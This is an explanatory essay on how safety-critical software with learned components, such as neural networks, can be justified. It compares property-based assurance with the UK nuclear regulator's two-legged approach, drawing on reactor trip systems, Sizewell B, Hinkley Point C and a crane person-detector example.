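# Property-Based Assurance and Independent Testing for Safety-Critical Software with Learned Components

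## How safety-critical software is justified, and what learning changes

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. It runs in pacemakers, anti-lock brakes, airliner flight controls and the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. Before it goes into service, someone has to justify it, which in a regulated industry means persuading a regulator that the system is safe enough for its job. Engineers have spent decades working out how to do this for programs that people write line by line. They know much less about how to justify a system with a learned component, which is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Most learned components are neural networks.

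Two ways of justifying software have come into dispute over learned components. The first is property-based assurance, in which the developer states the properties the system must have, such as accuracy, timing, reliability and safe failure, and gives an argument and evidence for each. The second is the two-legged approach of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear safety regulator. One leg is production excellence, a demonstration that the supplier specified, built and tested the system to accepted good practice. The other leg is independent confidence-building measures, in which people independent of the supplier check the finished product, its production and its testing.

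### Faults, probabilities and safety cases

In a reactor trip system, for example, sensors measure quantities such as temperature and pressure, and logic compares the readings with fixed limits. When a reading crosses its limit, the system shuts the reactor down, typically by releasing the control rods. The plant only occasionally needs the system to act, and each such occasion is called a demand. The most serious failure is not acting on a demand.

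Unlike the relays that did this work before computers, software does not wear out. In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) explained to Britain's nuclear safety advisers that a program can fail only because of a fault in its design. Such a fault is systematic, meaning that it produces the same failure whenever the conditions that trigger it recur. If the trip program mishandles a fast drop in pressure while one sensor is out for maintenance, it will fail every time that combination occurs, but it may run for twenty years before anyone finds out. Fitting spares protects against wear because four relays are unlikely to wear out in the same hour, but it does not help here because four copies of a program contain the same fault and will fail on the same demand. Littlewood and colleagues advised assuming that any program of reasonable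 size contains such faults.

A program that fails identically whenever the same conditions recur does not sound like something with a probability of failure. The uncertainty comes from the plant, since nobody knows which demand it will make next. Write p(x) for the probability that the next demand is x, and F for the set of demands on which the program fails. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is then

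pfd = Σ p(x), summed over every x in F.

The distribution p is the operational profile. It is a property of the plant, so the same software can have different pfds in different reactors. F is unknown, since the engineers would correct the program if they knew F.

A pfd of 10⁻⁴ means that the system fails, on average, on one demand in ten thousand. According to ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the guide for the regulator's inspectors, this is the best figure that can be justified for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. If the justification is not robust, inspectors should accept a claim no better than about 3 × 10⁻¹, or three failures in ten demands.

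Because F is unknown, any pfd is an estimate, stated with a confidence level that measures how surprising the evidence would be if the claim were false. For example, a test campaign of the size ONR has in mind, about 46,000 demands with no failures, supports the claim that the pfd is no worse than 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence. If the true pfd were worse, that many demands would produce at least one failure at least 99% of the time. ONR considers confidence levels of 95 to 99% conservative. A system can therefore have an excellent pfd that nobody can claim with much confidence, because the system hasn't been tested enough.

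Numbers like these are one part of a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Littlewood and colleagues point out that, strictly, software alone cannot have a safety case, since only a system that acts on its surroundings can hurt anyone. For the trip system, the top claim might be that it will shut this reactor down in time, with a pfd no higher than 10⁻⁴. Narrower claims support it, such as claims about the accuracy of the readings or what happens when a sensor fails. The "claims, arguments, evidence" notation lays out this structure, with an explicit argument linking each claim to its evidence. For example, an argument would explain why a timing analysis of the code is evidence about the speed of the whole system.

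The difficulty has usually been justifying the software before it enters service. In the early 1980s, Canada's CANDU reactors were among the first to use digital computers to decide when to shut the reactor down. Littlewood and colleagues report that over 288 computer-years of operation, every computer failure was safe, whereas about a quarter of the failures in the conventional parts of the system were potentially unsafe. But the regulator has to decide on a licence before such a record exists. Even afterwards, the study group warned, operating experience on this scale falls far short of showing that a system has no dangerous design fault.

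### What learning changes

The safety case for conventional software relies on stepwise refinement. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* describes the process in civil aviation. Engineers begin with requirements and a hazard analysis. They refine these into a specification that fixes the required output for a given input, then turn the specification into program logic, showing at each step how the result traces back to the original requirements. An assessor can then trace a line of code, such as one in the trip program that compares two readings, back to the reason for it.

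Training breaks this chain in several places. The fullest account for the nuclear case is *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for ONR by the London consultancy Adelard. In the trip system, for example, a network could replace the fixed limits, reading hundreds of sensor signals and deciding whether the core is approaching unsafe conditions. Adelard's companion document, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), includes among its possible applications a learned trip function backed up by a conventional system or an operator.

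The requirements for such a network would be incomplete. An engineer can write "trip if the core is heading for trouble", but cannot specify the right output for every pattern of several hundred signals. Adelard treats this as almost true by definition, because anyone who could state the expected behaviour for all possible inputs could probably program it without AI. Without a complete account of right behaviour, engineers cannot list every wrong behaviour either, so the hazard analysis starts out incomplete. Adelard's argument may not always hold. Goodloe mentions aircraft fuel management, where engineers already have conventional solutions and might turn to learning because it needs less computing power. A specification may well exist in such cases.

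Where a learned component has no complete written specification, its training data acts as the specification, whether or not it matches what the engineers intended. The developer collects examples, usually labelled with the right answer, and the network learns its behaviour from them. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US study, reaches the same conclusion and adds that such a specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. One of its examples is a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. For a reactor trip network, many of the accident examples would have to come from simulation because recordings of real accidents are scarce, and any flaw in the simulator would become part of the specification.

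Reviewers also cannot trace design intent into the trained network. Its behaviour depends on a large number of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a particular requirement, so a reviewer cannot read the network as they would read code. Corrections can cause serious failures even in ordinary software. Littlewood and colleagues describe a change to American telephone switches that seemed too small to need testing but cut off long-distance calls on the Eastern seaboard for several hours. The risk is greater with a learned component because retraining alters its behaviour on all inputs, including those it used to handle correctly. Adelard therefore expects corrections to introduce new errors, and the developer has to repeat all the testing after each correction.

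Once training has stopped, the failures of a network are still systematic in principle. The set F from the formula above exists, but nobody can describe it in terms an engineer could use, and Adelard thinks it more practical to treat the failures as if they were random. (Components that go on learning in service are another matter. Their developer would have to show that every possible change of behaviour is safe, which Adelard regards as infeasible in most cases.)

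The remaining difference between learned components and ordinary software is one of degree. In both, success on one input does not guarantee success on a similar one. Littlewood and colleagues made this point about ordinary software in 1998 by contrasting it with a bridge. If a bridge survives a load of ten tonnes, an engineer can usually assume that it will survive eight. Adelard describes the output of an AI model as often a "poorly behaved function" of its inputs, with edge cases and artefacts that can go undetected between two successful tests.

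The difference is still large, because testers of conventional code can find the branches where a program's behavior changes. The aviation guidelines call for tests that exercise every possible outcome of each decision in the most critical software. The usual counterpart for a neural network is to check that the tests activate every neuron, which Goodloe considers easy to achieve and not very meaningful. Testers are left to assume that the network behaves smoothly between the examples in its data. The National Academies consider safety to depend on this, and some learning algorithms have inherent difficulty achieving it.

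Adelard concludes from this that a learned component cannot at present achieve the pfd of conventional software, and that the obstacles are effectively insurmountable with current technology for all but the simplest applications. This is an engineering judgement based on the reasoning above, not on measured failure rates. UK nuclear operators must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, so a learned component could still be accepted if it removed more risk than it introduced and the remaining risk was tolerable.

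### Where the dispute comes from

Both of ONR's legs are difficult to apply to trained networks. Good practice in training them is new and changes quickly, which makes production excellence hard to define, and independent assessors can often do little with a trained network except test it from outside. Adelard's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), also written for ONR, advised the regulator to consider a more fine-grained use of claims, arguments and evidence, as well as property-based approaches, "to replace PE/ICBMs", the abbreviations for the two legs. Adelard objected that ONR attaches no specific claims to either leg, so an assessor who finds a gap in one cannot easily tell how much it matters. The Route Map of March 2026 repeats the advice word for word.

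It is hard to tell how firmly Adelard recommends this. The advice is only to "consider" the change, and Adelard's 2021 recommendations also include working out how the two legs should apply to AI, which would be odd if it expected them to be dropped soon. In the *Characterisation*, which has the same date as the Route Map, Adelard expects systems with learned components to follow the two-legged approach like any other computer-based system. ONR reissued its guide in December 2023 without technical changes and still requires both legs to be sound.

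Adelard also has an interest in the outcome, which is a reason to look for support elsewhere. It sells assurance services, and in the 2021 report it promoted Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases that the report's lead author, Robin Bloomfield, had devised with John Rushby. (Bloomfield was also in the 1998 study group.) The National Academies and Goodloe support Adelard's view of what learning changes, but they take no position on whether ONR should replace its two legs.

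### What is claimed, and who checks it

Property-based assurance and independent checking are compatible, because the first concerns what the developer claims and the second concerns who checks the claim. The developer can claim that the system has a certain property or that somebody applied a certain technique in making it. The supplier or someone independent can check either kind of claim, and ONR's guide allows for every combination.

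| | The supplier checks | People independent of the supplier check |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim: the system has a property** | The supplier runs statistical tests to show that the trip system's pfd is no worse than 10⁻⁴ | An independent team runs statistical tests for the same claim |
| **Claim: somebody applied a technique** | The supplier shows from its records that its programmers followed a nuclear software standard | An independent team audits whether the programmers followed the standard |

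An independent team can check a property, even one that the supplier would otherwise have checked. If the supplier has already run the statistical tests, ONR does not expect anyone to repeat them, but it wants an independent assessment of whether they were adequate.

Doubts about claims based on technique predate AI. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a chapter on the assessment of critical software, states that no causal connection between a developer's methods and the quality of the product has been reliably demonstrated. But it also assumes that the developer must convince an independent assessor. Its position is therefore to demand evidence of the software's properties and keep the independent assessment. Read literally, Adelard's phrase would remove both the reliance on technique and the requirement for independent checks. A regulator could accept the first change and reject the second without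 contradiction.

Property-based testing, despite its name, is different from property-based assurance. A tool generates many inputs and checks each output against a stated rule. For the trip system, the rule might be that any reading above its limit leads to a trip, and the tool would try thousands of combinations of readings to find one that breaks it. Finding one proves that the program has a fault. If thousands of tests pass, they give some evidence for that one property, which a safety case can use alongside other evidence, but they do not yield a pfd unless the tool draws its inputs from the operational profile.

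## The case for independent confidence-building measures

ONR's inspectors judge nuclear safety cases against a published set of Safety Assessment Principles. The principle for software, ESS.27, applies where a system's reliability depends significantly on software. Under it, the operator should establish that the developers complied with appropriate standards and practices throughout. The two legs come from the explanatory paragraphs beneath the principle, and ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (NS-TAST-GD-046) sets out how to apply them. The plant's operator must make the case, even where another company wrote the software.

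The current issue of the guide, the seventh, is due for review in December 2026. ONR's web page *Technical assessment guides (TAGs)* listed no newer issue on 19 November. ONR is also rewriting the principles. According to ONR (2026), the consultation on a draft closed in September, and the final version should appear by the end of the year.

An operator claiming a pfd lower than about 3 × 10⁻¹ must satisfy both legs. ONR chose this threshold so that the rule would clearly cover claims of around 10⁻¹, which fall within the general industrial standard IEC 61508. The system's class, which reflects the importance of its safety functions, limits how much lower a pfd the operator can claim. A reactor trip system is normally class 1.

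| Class | Claim ONR will initially accept (pfd) | Best claim ONR will allow (pfd) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

Operators cannot avoid these limits by combining low-integrity computer systems. If several such systems help to control the same accident, ONR wants the total claim for them to be no better than about 10⁻¹, because one systematic fault could disable more than one of them. It also wants the case for the software to be based mainly on analysis of the design and code and supported by statistical testing. ONR would consider a case for a figure below 10⁻⁴ if software engineering improved enough.

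### Production excellence

Under the first leg, the developers must follow current standards for safety software, work under a modern quality management system and run a test programme that checks every function. For a class 1 system, ONR expects the tests to run every line of code and cover the program's branches and paths. After installation, the operator runs the hardware, typically for 400 hours, and then tests the complete system before commissioning with radioactive material begins. For a reactor, testing the complete system takes perhaps a year.

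This leg already requires a good deal of independence. People who took no part in specifying or designing the system must validate it before installation. The demonstration on site must be done by people who took no part in specifying, designing or manufacturing it. For class 1 systems, the people who verify and validate should belong to a separate department, ideally with different managers, but they can still work for the supplier.

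ONR allows for weaknesses in a supplier's process. If the assessment finds one, the operator carries out compensating activities aimed at it. Suppose the supplier of a trip system kept no records of its code reviews. The operator might respond with static analysis, which examines a program without running it. That would address the weakness in the first leg, but it would not count towards the second. An independent team could still use static analysis for the second leg, but it would have to use a suitably different method, such as another tool, so that the operator does not count the same evidence twice.

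### The independent leg

The independent team makes what ONR calls a "searching analysis" of the final product. It checks how the supplier designed and produced the system, including whether the specification was adequate and whether the supplier interpreted it correctly. It also assesses the whole test programme and traces the tests to the specification.

For class 1 systems, ONR also expects the machine code to be examined. A processor runs machine code, not source code, so a review of the source could miss a compiler error or an unwanted addition. The remedy is to translate the machine code back into a form that an analyst can compare with the specification. Either leg can include this work. Either can also include statistical testing, although manufacturers generally do not do it. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear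 energy* reports that its own researchers' methods have provided evidence for licensing this kind of software.

The independent team should use different checking methods from the supplier's wherever reasonably practicable, because a tool that cannot detect a certain kind of fault will miss it no matter who runs it. New techniques need an especially thorough demonstration before the team relies on them. For class 1 systems, people who are independent of this team also judge whether its combination of measures is adequate.

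The independent team normally starts only when the supplier has finished its work, including any compensating activities. The operator can argue for an exception if the code has already passed the manufacturer's independent verification. ONR stresses this rule without explaining it, but there are two likely reasons. An analysis of a draft may not hold for the final version, because later changes can add faults. Also, outsiders who help to debug drafts become part of production, and their findings no longer show how well the supplier's own checks work.

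Any fault the team finds after the supplier has finished is one the supplier's process missed. ONR therefore treats a significant number of faults as evidence against the process as well as the product. Besides correcting the faults, the operator must thoroughly re-examine production to establish that similar errors have not arisen elsewhere, then repeat enough of the independent measures to show that the corrected system meets its safety requirements.

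### Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C

Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the Suffolk coast, started up in 1995 with a computer-based primary protection system from the American company Westinghouse. The system had four redundant channels and acted when two agreed. According to *Sizewell B* in Hansard, the record of Parliament, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, would not consent to the software's use until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. The inspectorate wanted excellence of production, independent design assessment and comprehensive testing from prototype to production, and it published its requirements.

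Nuclear Electric reviewed and analysed Westinghouse's software extensively. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes the part of this work that used the MALPAS analysis tools. The analysts examined existing code rather than helping to write it. Two Nuclear Electric engineers, Pavey and Winsborrow, worked on demonstrating that the memory chips' contents were equivalent to the source code, which is close to the machine-code check that ONR now expects.

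The validation was publicly disputed before the reactor started. In December 1992, the MP Llew Smith asked how far the inspectorate had relied on other countries' regulators when assessing the system's reliability (Hansard, 1992). He also asked about progress in validating the system against the latest international standards and in installing a secondary protection system that used no computers.

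Because Sizewell B had that secondary system, its safety did not depend on the software alone. The decision to let the plant operate therefore does not show that the two legs, production excellence and independent checks, would have been enough without a backup. ONR has since made this arrangement a general expectation. Where the most important safety functions need diverse systems and one is computer-based, ONR expects that another should not be.

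Hinkley Point C, under construction in Somerset, shows how the rule applies to a current project. It uses the French EPR reactor design, whose UK safety report did not include a section on justifying software-based systems until its fourth issue (EDF, 2012). This may reflect a difference between countries. In an Adelard paper on smart devices, Guerra notes that the UK's approach and those of other countries still differ significantly despite efforts to harmonise them.

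The plant's operator needed an independent check of the protection software before loading fuel. *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (Nuclear Engineering International, April 2020) reported that the engineering firm Atkins would do the check with MALPAS. Atkins planned to begin with a trial analysis to demonstrate the method, in keeping with ONR's advice to prove techniques before use. It expected the work to be the largest formal proof yet completed with MALPAS.

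Four years later, the supplier, Framatome, was still testing the software at its facility in Erlangen, Germany. ONR (2024) describes an inspection of the functional tests on version 1; version 2 is effectively the one to be delivered to the site. The inspectors also wanted evidence on an open regulatory issue about how the project managed its test procedures.

Atkins had exclusive rights to use MALPAS, which analysts had already applied at Sizewell B and at Temelín in the Czech Republic. This history makes the tool easier to trust, but if regulators and operators keep choosing it and only one firm can use it, any type of fault it tends to miss could go unnoticed at several plants.

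### Reasons for a second leg

The most familiar reason is that suppliers miss their own errors. Suppose a specification calls for a trip if the pressure falls by more than a set amount within ten seconds. The supplier's engineers take this to mean comparing readings exactly ten seconds apart, which misses a sharp fall followed by a partial recovery. A programmer writes the code that way, and a tester who learned the requirement from the same engineers writes a test that the code passes. Nobody has been careless, and a tester from another department might well make the same mistake. Someone who comes to the specification fresh has a better chance of reading it differently.

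A good process also does not guarantee a good product, a point Adelard makes in its 2021 report despite criticising the two legs. A standard can recommend techniques that improve software on average, but only evidence about a particular system can show whether that system has improved, and by how much. This is a reason to examine the product, but it does not show that doing so is enough. According to a common position of nuclear regulators, published by ONR, it is widely accepted that safety assessment cannot consist only of verifying and testing the finished code, because the quality of the specification, design and coding methods also matters.

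The reason most relevant to property-based assurance is that outsiders can check a system without accepting the supplier's argument for it. A reviewer of a safety case follows the argument from each claim to its evidence and may find a weak step, but tends to focus on the properties that the case's author thought of. An analyst who goes straight to the code might find a problem that no claim in the case mentions, such as a timer that overflows after several months of continuous running.

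These reasons rest more on experience and judgement than on measurement. Adelard found gaps in both the theory and the evidence connecting particular techniques to the properties of a whole system. For example, static analysis might find no faults in a program, but there is no established theory for deriving a probability of failure on demand (pfd) from that result. The reasons therefore strongly support independent checking, but they are a much weaker basis for estimating how much reliability it adds.

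### What each leg is supposed to establish

Adelard's objection that the two legs lack specific claims starts from ONR's wording. "Production excellence" could mean that the process was excellent or that its products were excellent too. ONR's descriptions of the second leg also differ. In one place it is a thorough assessment of whether the system is fit for purpose. In another it is the confidence that comes from applying independent techniques, which could be much less. Adelard sets out three ways to read the combination:

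- Each leg establishes on its own that the system is fit for purpose. Having both gives more confidence because they are dissimilar, partly because the independent team planned its work without using the results of the first leg.
- Production excellence establishes fitness for purpose. The independent team then looks for weak points in that case and concentrates its effort there, so its own assessment is only partial.
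- Production excellence establishes that the process and the artefacts it produced are excellent. The independent measures establish that the system is fit for purpose.

The choice of reading matters in practice when evidence is missing. Suppose the supplier of a trip system refuses to release its source code, so the independent team cannot do static analysis. On the first reading, the operator still has one complete argument but has lost some of the extra confidence from the other. On the second, the loss matters only if the code was one of the first leg's apparent weak points. On the third, the operator has lost a large part of its only evidence that the system is fit for purpose.

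ONR's guide gives some support to all three readings. ONR wants the strategy for independent measures settled at the start of a project, before there are any production results, which fits the first reading. It also wants the measures to address gaps in knowledge of the system's performance, which fits the second. It describes the rule's philosophy as high-quality production plus a thorough examination of fitness for purpose, which is close to the third reading.

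The best defence of ONR's rule is that some vagueness is useful. If every independent check had to support a stated claim, the team would look only where somebody had already made a claim, and the rule would lose the advantage of outsiders who need not accept the supplier's argument. The operator still has to justify its techniques for the particular system, and for class 1 systems somebody else has to judge whether the techniques together are adequate. An operator could state in its safety case what each check is meant to show, without any change to the rule.

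This reply works fairly well for conventional software, where inspectors have precedents and long experience of what various techniques find, but it is less convincing for learned components. Adelard points out that the experts who write standards judge techniques based on the systems they have assessed, and have not fully recorded their reasons. Without those reasons, it is hard to work out an equivalent set of techniques for a new technology. Adelard proposed modelling the different readings under a range of assumptions, such as how effective the checks are and which kinds of error are most common, to see which leads to better regulatory decisions.

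ONR's proposed replacement for ESS.27 answers part of the objection. The new principle, EDS.21 in the 2026 draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, aims both kinds of work at systematic faults. Good production minimises these faults, and independent assessment builds confidence that the risk of systematic failure has been minimised. This makes the second leg mainly a check on the first, which does not quite match any of Adelard's three readings. But a minimised risk may still be too high, and the draft does not connect either kind of work to a particular pfd. It also omits the call for complete checking of the final software, and says only that the independence and extent of the assessment will vary with the claim. The guide could still include that call, since ONR says it is separating its key expectations from supporting guidance.

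### Applying the independent leg to a trained network

The reactor trip network consists of a fairly short program, which mostly multiplies and adds, and a large file of weights. Static analysis of the program works much as it does for any other software. It can show that no calculation overflows and that the program never reads outside its allotted memory. It can also help to show that a decision always arrives in time, which may be easier than usual because a simple network performs the same number of operations for every input. A trip system needs all of these properties, but the same program with different weights would pass the same analysis and might never trip the reactor.

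The team also learns little from code coverage, because a single input can run almost every line. The check on the machine code still partly works. The team can confirm, bit by bit, that the installed memory holds the approved program and weights, which would reveal a corrupted or substituted network. But it cannot translate the weights back into a design to compare with a specification. Adelard does not settle which tools could provide a searching analysis of such a system, but suggests static analysis, simulation and automatic checking of stated properties as candidates.

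The team can still check the design and production process, but it has to look at different things. It can investigate where the training data came from and whether the simulated accidents are realistic. It can also label a sample of the examples itself, compare its labels with the supplier's, and check that no test examples were used in training. These checks may be the most valuable ones left, because they can expose mistakes that the supplier's own test data would share. However, they do not show that training turned the data into the intended behaviour. Adelard asks how anyone can check a specification embedded in the data, and ONR's guide does not answer this question.

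The team can still assess the test programme, for example by checking whether the test conditions resemble those in the plant. But it cannot trace every test to a written requirement if the requirements are incomplete, and it is unclear what testing every function would mean for a network whose one function is to respond correctly to an enormous variety of inputs. Most of the remaining options for assessing the trained behaviour are forms of black-box testing, in which the team chooses inputs and observes the outputs.

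This change affects statistical testing least because testers don't need to inspect the system's internals. Testing becomes harder if the network's output depends on earlier readings, since each test must then reproduce a sequence of readings. ONR already advises designers of conventional safety systems to keep such sequences short.

Relying on black-box tests also makes it difficult to use dissimilar methods. If the supplier tested the network by sampling inputs, and the independent team can do little except sample more, both use the same method. The team can make its tests differ more from the supplier's by using another simulator or collecting its own data, but both options take time and money, and recordings of real accidents will be scarce for the team as well.

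Learned components also make it harder for the independent team to get the information it needs. ONR warns that operators already need suppliers' cooperation to obtain source code for static analysis. For a learned component, the team would also want the training data, the labels and a record of the training process. A supplier that bought a pre-trained network from another company might not have them. Adelard recommends that ONR develop principles for when access to such details is necessary and how an operator might compensate without it.

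Finally, ONR's response to a large number of faults is based on the assumption that a finished product should contain few. But a learned component may have an expected error rate. Adelard gives the example of an image classifier that should recognise a traffic light 80% of the time. If it gets one image in five wrong, it is performing as expected, and the errors are weak evidence about whether its developers were careless. An independent team that found forty missed trips in a reactor network would have good reason to reject the network, but the team would also need to know how many failures the supplier had predicted before drawing a conclusion about the supplier's process. The operator would also struggle to establish that similar errors had not arisen elsewhere, because there would be no faulty line of code to search for.

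## The case for arguing from properties

An operator who follows ONR's two legs knows what work to do, but has to decide what each piece of work shows about the system. Property-based assurance instead starts with what must be true of the finished system.

In *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, a talk to an international group of dependability researchers, Stroud (2026) showed a car's certificate from the MOT, Britain's annual roadworthiness test. The car passed in April 2026, although the tester noted a nail in a front tyre. The certificate shows that the car met the standard on the day, but a driver planning a long journey would want to know about the tyre.

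British safety law has encouraged this way of thinking for fifty years. As Stroud recounts, employers used to follow many detailed rules, often written in response to accidents, until a 1974 Act set goals and let employers decide how to meet them. After the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, offshore operators had to submit safety cases. In 1997, the Ministry of Defence issued the first standard to explicitly require a software safety case, according to *Safety and Assurance Cases*, a history written from Adelard's perspective.

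### The strategy triangle

Adelard, where Stroud works, draws the ways of justifying a system as a triangle. One corner is compliance with standards, which includes assessing how much any departure from them matters. The second is the system's properties, such as its functions, performance, dependability and security. The third is vulnerability assessment, which aims to show that the system is free of certain known kinds of fault, such as run-time errors or errors the compiler introduced.

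The corners are meant to work together. *Safety Justification Frameworks* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012) called them rule-based, risk-informed and goal-based, with properties at the goal-based corner. The paper, written for the European nuclear software research project HARMONICS, proposed safety cases built mainly on properties, but standards still had two uses. Design rules, such as keeping critical and less critical equipment apart, limit what a failure can affect, so there is less to argue about. Good quality control makes the evidence more trustworthy, for example by ensuring that the engineers tested the right version. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of the project's results treats the three strategies as complementary.

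Adelard's advice that ONR consider replacing its two legs is therefore less drastic than it sounds. The safety case would still include evidence about the production process, but only where it supported a claim about the product.

### Five kinds of step

Adelard has reduced the arguments in the claims, arguments, evidence notation to five standard forms, which it calls building blocks. To illustrate them, suppose a nuclear site moves waste containers with a remotely operated crane in a yard where people sometimes work. Cameras feed a neural network that looks for people near the load, and the crane stops when the network finds one.

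- Decomposition divides a claim into parts. "The detector is adequately dependable" might become six claims, about accuracy, timing, reliability, robustness, behaviour on failure and security.
- Concretion makes a vague term precise. "Near the load" might become "within six metres of the load".
- Substitution moves from a claim about one thing to a claim about an equivalent thing. If the supplier tested the network on a workstation but the crane runs a compressed version, the author has to show that the two behave alike.
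- Calculation or proof derives a claim mathematically.
- Evidence incorporation attaches a test result, analysis or record to the claim it directly supports.

The detector's time limit, for example, can be calculated. Suppose the load travels at 1 metre per second and a person walks towards it at 1.6. The crane takes 1.5 seconds to stop, during which the load moves 0.75 metres and the person walks 2.4, so braking takes up 3.15 of the six metres. Before braking, the load and the person close the remaining 2.85 metres at a combined 2.6 metres per second, which gives the detector about 1.1 seconds to find the person and send the stop command. A reviewer who thinks people in the yard might run can see that the walking speed is the figure to change.

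For conventional software, an author can continue in this way down to the code. Bishop and colleagues consider a computer that must keep a plant in a certain condition. They divide the top claim into two claims, that the specification is adequate to guarantee the condition and that the software implements the specification correctly. They then divide one part of the second claim, that the software performs its required functions, into eight smaller claims. Two of these are that the operating system repeats the same sequence of actions in cycles of fixed length and that the program in the machine matches the source code the analysts examined. Engineers know how to check claims like these, but they have no similar way to break down claims about the crane's network, whose specification is largely its training data.

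### The crane detector's evidence

Adelard's 2021 report for ONR includes an autonomous crane with automatic object detection as an example application. The crane falls into the highest of four levels of assurance difficulty on the report's illustrative scale. A system of similar importance that only advised an operator would be two levels lower. The detector described here can stop the crane but does not drive it, so it probably belongs between those two levels.

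| Property | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The network finds a stated share of the people within six metres, with few false alarms | Results on labelled images from the yard that the developers did not use in training |
| Timing | The stop command follows within 1.1 seconds | Timing analysis of the program and measurements on the installed processor |
| Reliability | The detector fails on no more than a stated fraction of approaches by people | Trials of whole approaches, chosen to match real operations |
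| Robustness | The detector still works in rain, glare and darkness, and with unusual clothing or postures | Tests that vary these conditions separately and together |
| Behaviour on failure | The crane stops if a camera, the processor or a connection fails | Tests in which engineers disconnect cables, freeze the picture and corrupt data |
| Security | An attacker cannot disable or deceive the detector | Records of where the data and weights came from, and attempted attacks |

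Existing methods can produce most of the timing evidence. For accuracy, engineers have well-defined measures, such as recall (the share of the people present that the network finds) and precision (the share of its detections that are people), but they may lack suitable images. Site rules are meant to keep people away from moving loads, so recordings of people close to one will be rare. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the same difficulty with a network for finding defects in radiographs of welds, because good manufacturing leaves few defects to learn from. For the yard, developers can use synthetic images or images from other sites, but they then need a substitution argument that these are close enough to the real yard. It is also unclear whether anyone can define precisely what counts as a person in an image.

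Reliability is harder because it cannot be calculated from accuracy alone. Suppose the network misses a person in 5% of frames and sees ten frames in the time available. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing someone in all ten would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But the network might miss a worker in a yellow suit crouching beside a yellow container in every frame. If one approach in a hundred is like that, the network fails on at least 1% of approaches. Both failure rates are consistent with missing a person in 5% of frames. To choose between them, the author needs evidence about how misses cluster, which a larger collection of separate images will not provide.

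Robustness tests cannot cover every possible combination of conditions. A team can test rain, low sun and a kneeling worker separately, but good results on each do not establish that the network will cope with all three together. Proof methods can help with small, precisely defined changes to an image, but nobody has precisely defined how a wet November evening changes one.

The evidence is stronger for some failures than for others. Engineers can unplug a camera and check that the crane stops. But when the network misses a person, its output is the same as for an empty yard, so nothing triggers a stop. The developers can make the network more cautious, just as designers might bias a face-recognition lock towards refusing entry, to use Adelard's example. The crane will then stop unnecessarily more often, and the operators may look for ways to switch the detector off. Faults in the ordinary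 software around the network can also be dangerous. Adelard's 2021 report cites a robot in which an invalid number in the code could cause uncontrolled acceleration.

The same report gives a security example, a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from YOLOv2, a widely used object detector. The team can test the crane's network against known attacks of this kind, but passing those tests is weak evidence that it will resist new ones.

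All six claims concern the system as installed. In the sandbox, regulators and nuclear operators worked through two proposed uses of AI together and organised their mock safety cases under three main claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them initially, and it will meet them in the future. The third claim is easy to overlook. If the site changed the colour of its overalls, the evidence for the accuracy of the crane's software might no longer apply, even though the software was the same. ONR wants operators to have a method for deciding which changes call for new evidence, since not every change requires gathering all of it again.

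### What a missing technique costs

Suppose the crane's supplier followed every recommendation in a standard except to have the labels on the training images independently checked. An assessor working from the standard can see that this check is missing, but not how much it matters. In a property-based case, the labels support the accuracy claim, so the assessor can ask how many wrong labels would push recall below the required figure, then have someone check a sample.

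Adelard's 2021 report distinguishes techniques that provide evidence of a system property, such as its timing or reliability, from techniques that look for defects in the code and so provide only indirect evidence. Standards typically recommend different techniques depending on how important the system is. The central argument for properties is that, without a theory connecting the techniques to the properties, nobody can calculate what an extra technique adds or what a less critical system loses by omitting it. The lack of such a theory also makes lists of recommended techniques hard to adapt to a new technology.

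Compliance with a standard can even be nearly irrelevant to the safety of a learned component. Adelard gives ISO 22737, a standard for low-speed automated driving, as an "egregious example". It excludes sensors based on machine learning and requires only about five tests, so a vehicle could meet it without anyone finding out much about how well its network detects pedestrians.

Others make the same complaint about aviation. *Property Driven Continuous Assurance of Software Designs* (2024), slides from a project involving the aerospace company Honeywell, compares the documents required for aircraft certification to the tip of an iceberg. Much of the assurance comes from the expertise and activity behind the documents. Regulators barely see this work, so they find it hard to judge how much confidence the quality of compliance justifies. An earlier National Academies study also recommended explicit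 claims about dependability.

The argument has a weakness, however, because no approach to assurance has a theory for inferring a probability of failure on demand from static analysis. Presenting this weak inference as a claim, an argument and evidence does not strengthen it. Property-based assurance does make the gap visible, which helps a regulator decide whether to discount the claim or ask for research, but it does not demonstrate that the system is safe.

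The nuclear industry has tried to make the connections between techniques and properties explicit for smart devices, which are instruments containing software, such as pressure sensors. Its SING project mapped techniques to properties, and Adelard's 2021 report also cites an annex to International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guidance that does the same. The IAEA's *Dependability Assessment of Software for Safety Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2018) uses claims, arguments and evidence to assess properties including safety, reliability, availability, maintainability and security.

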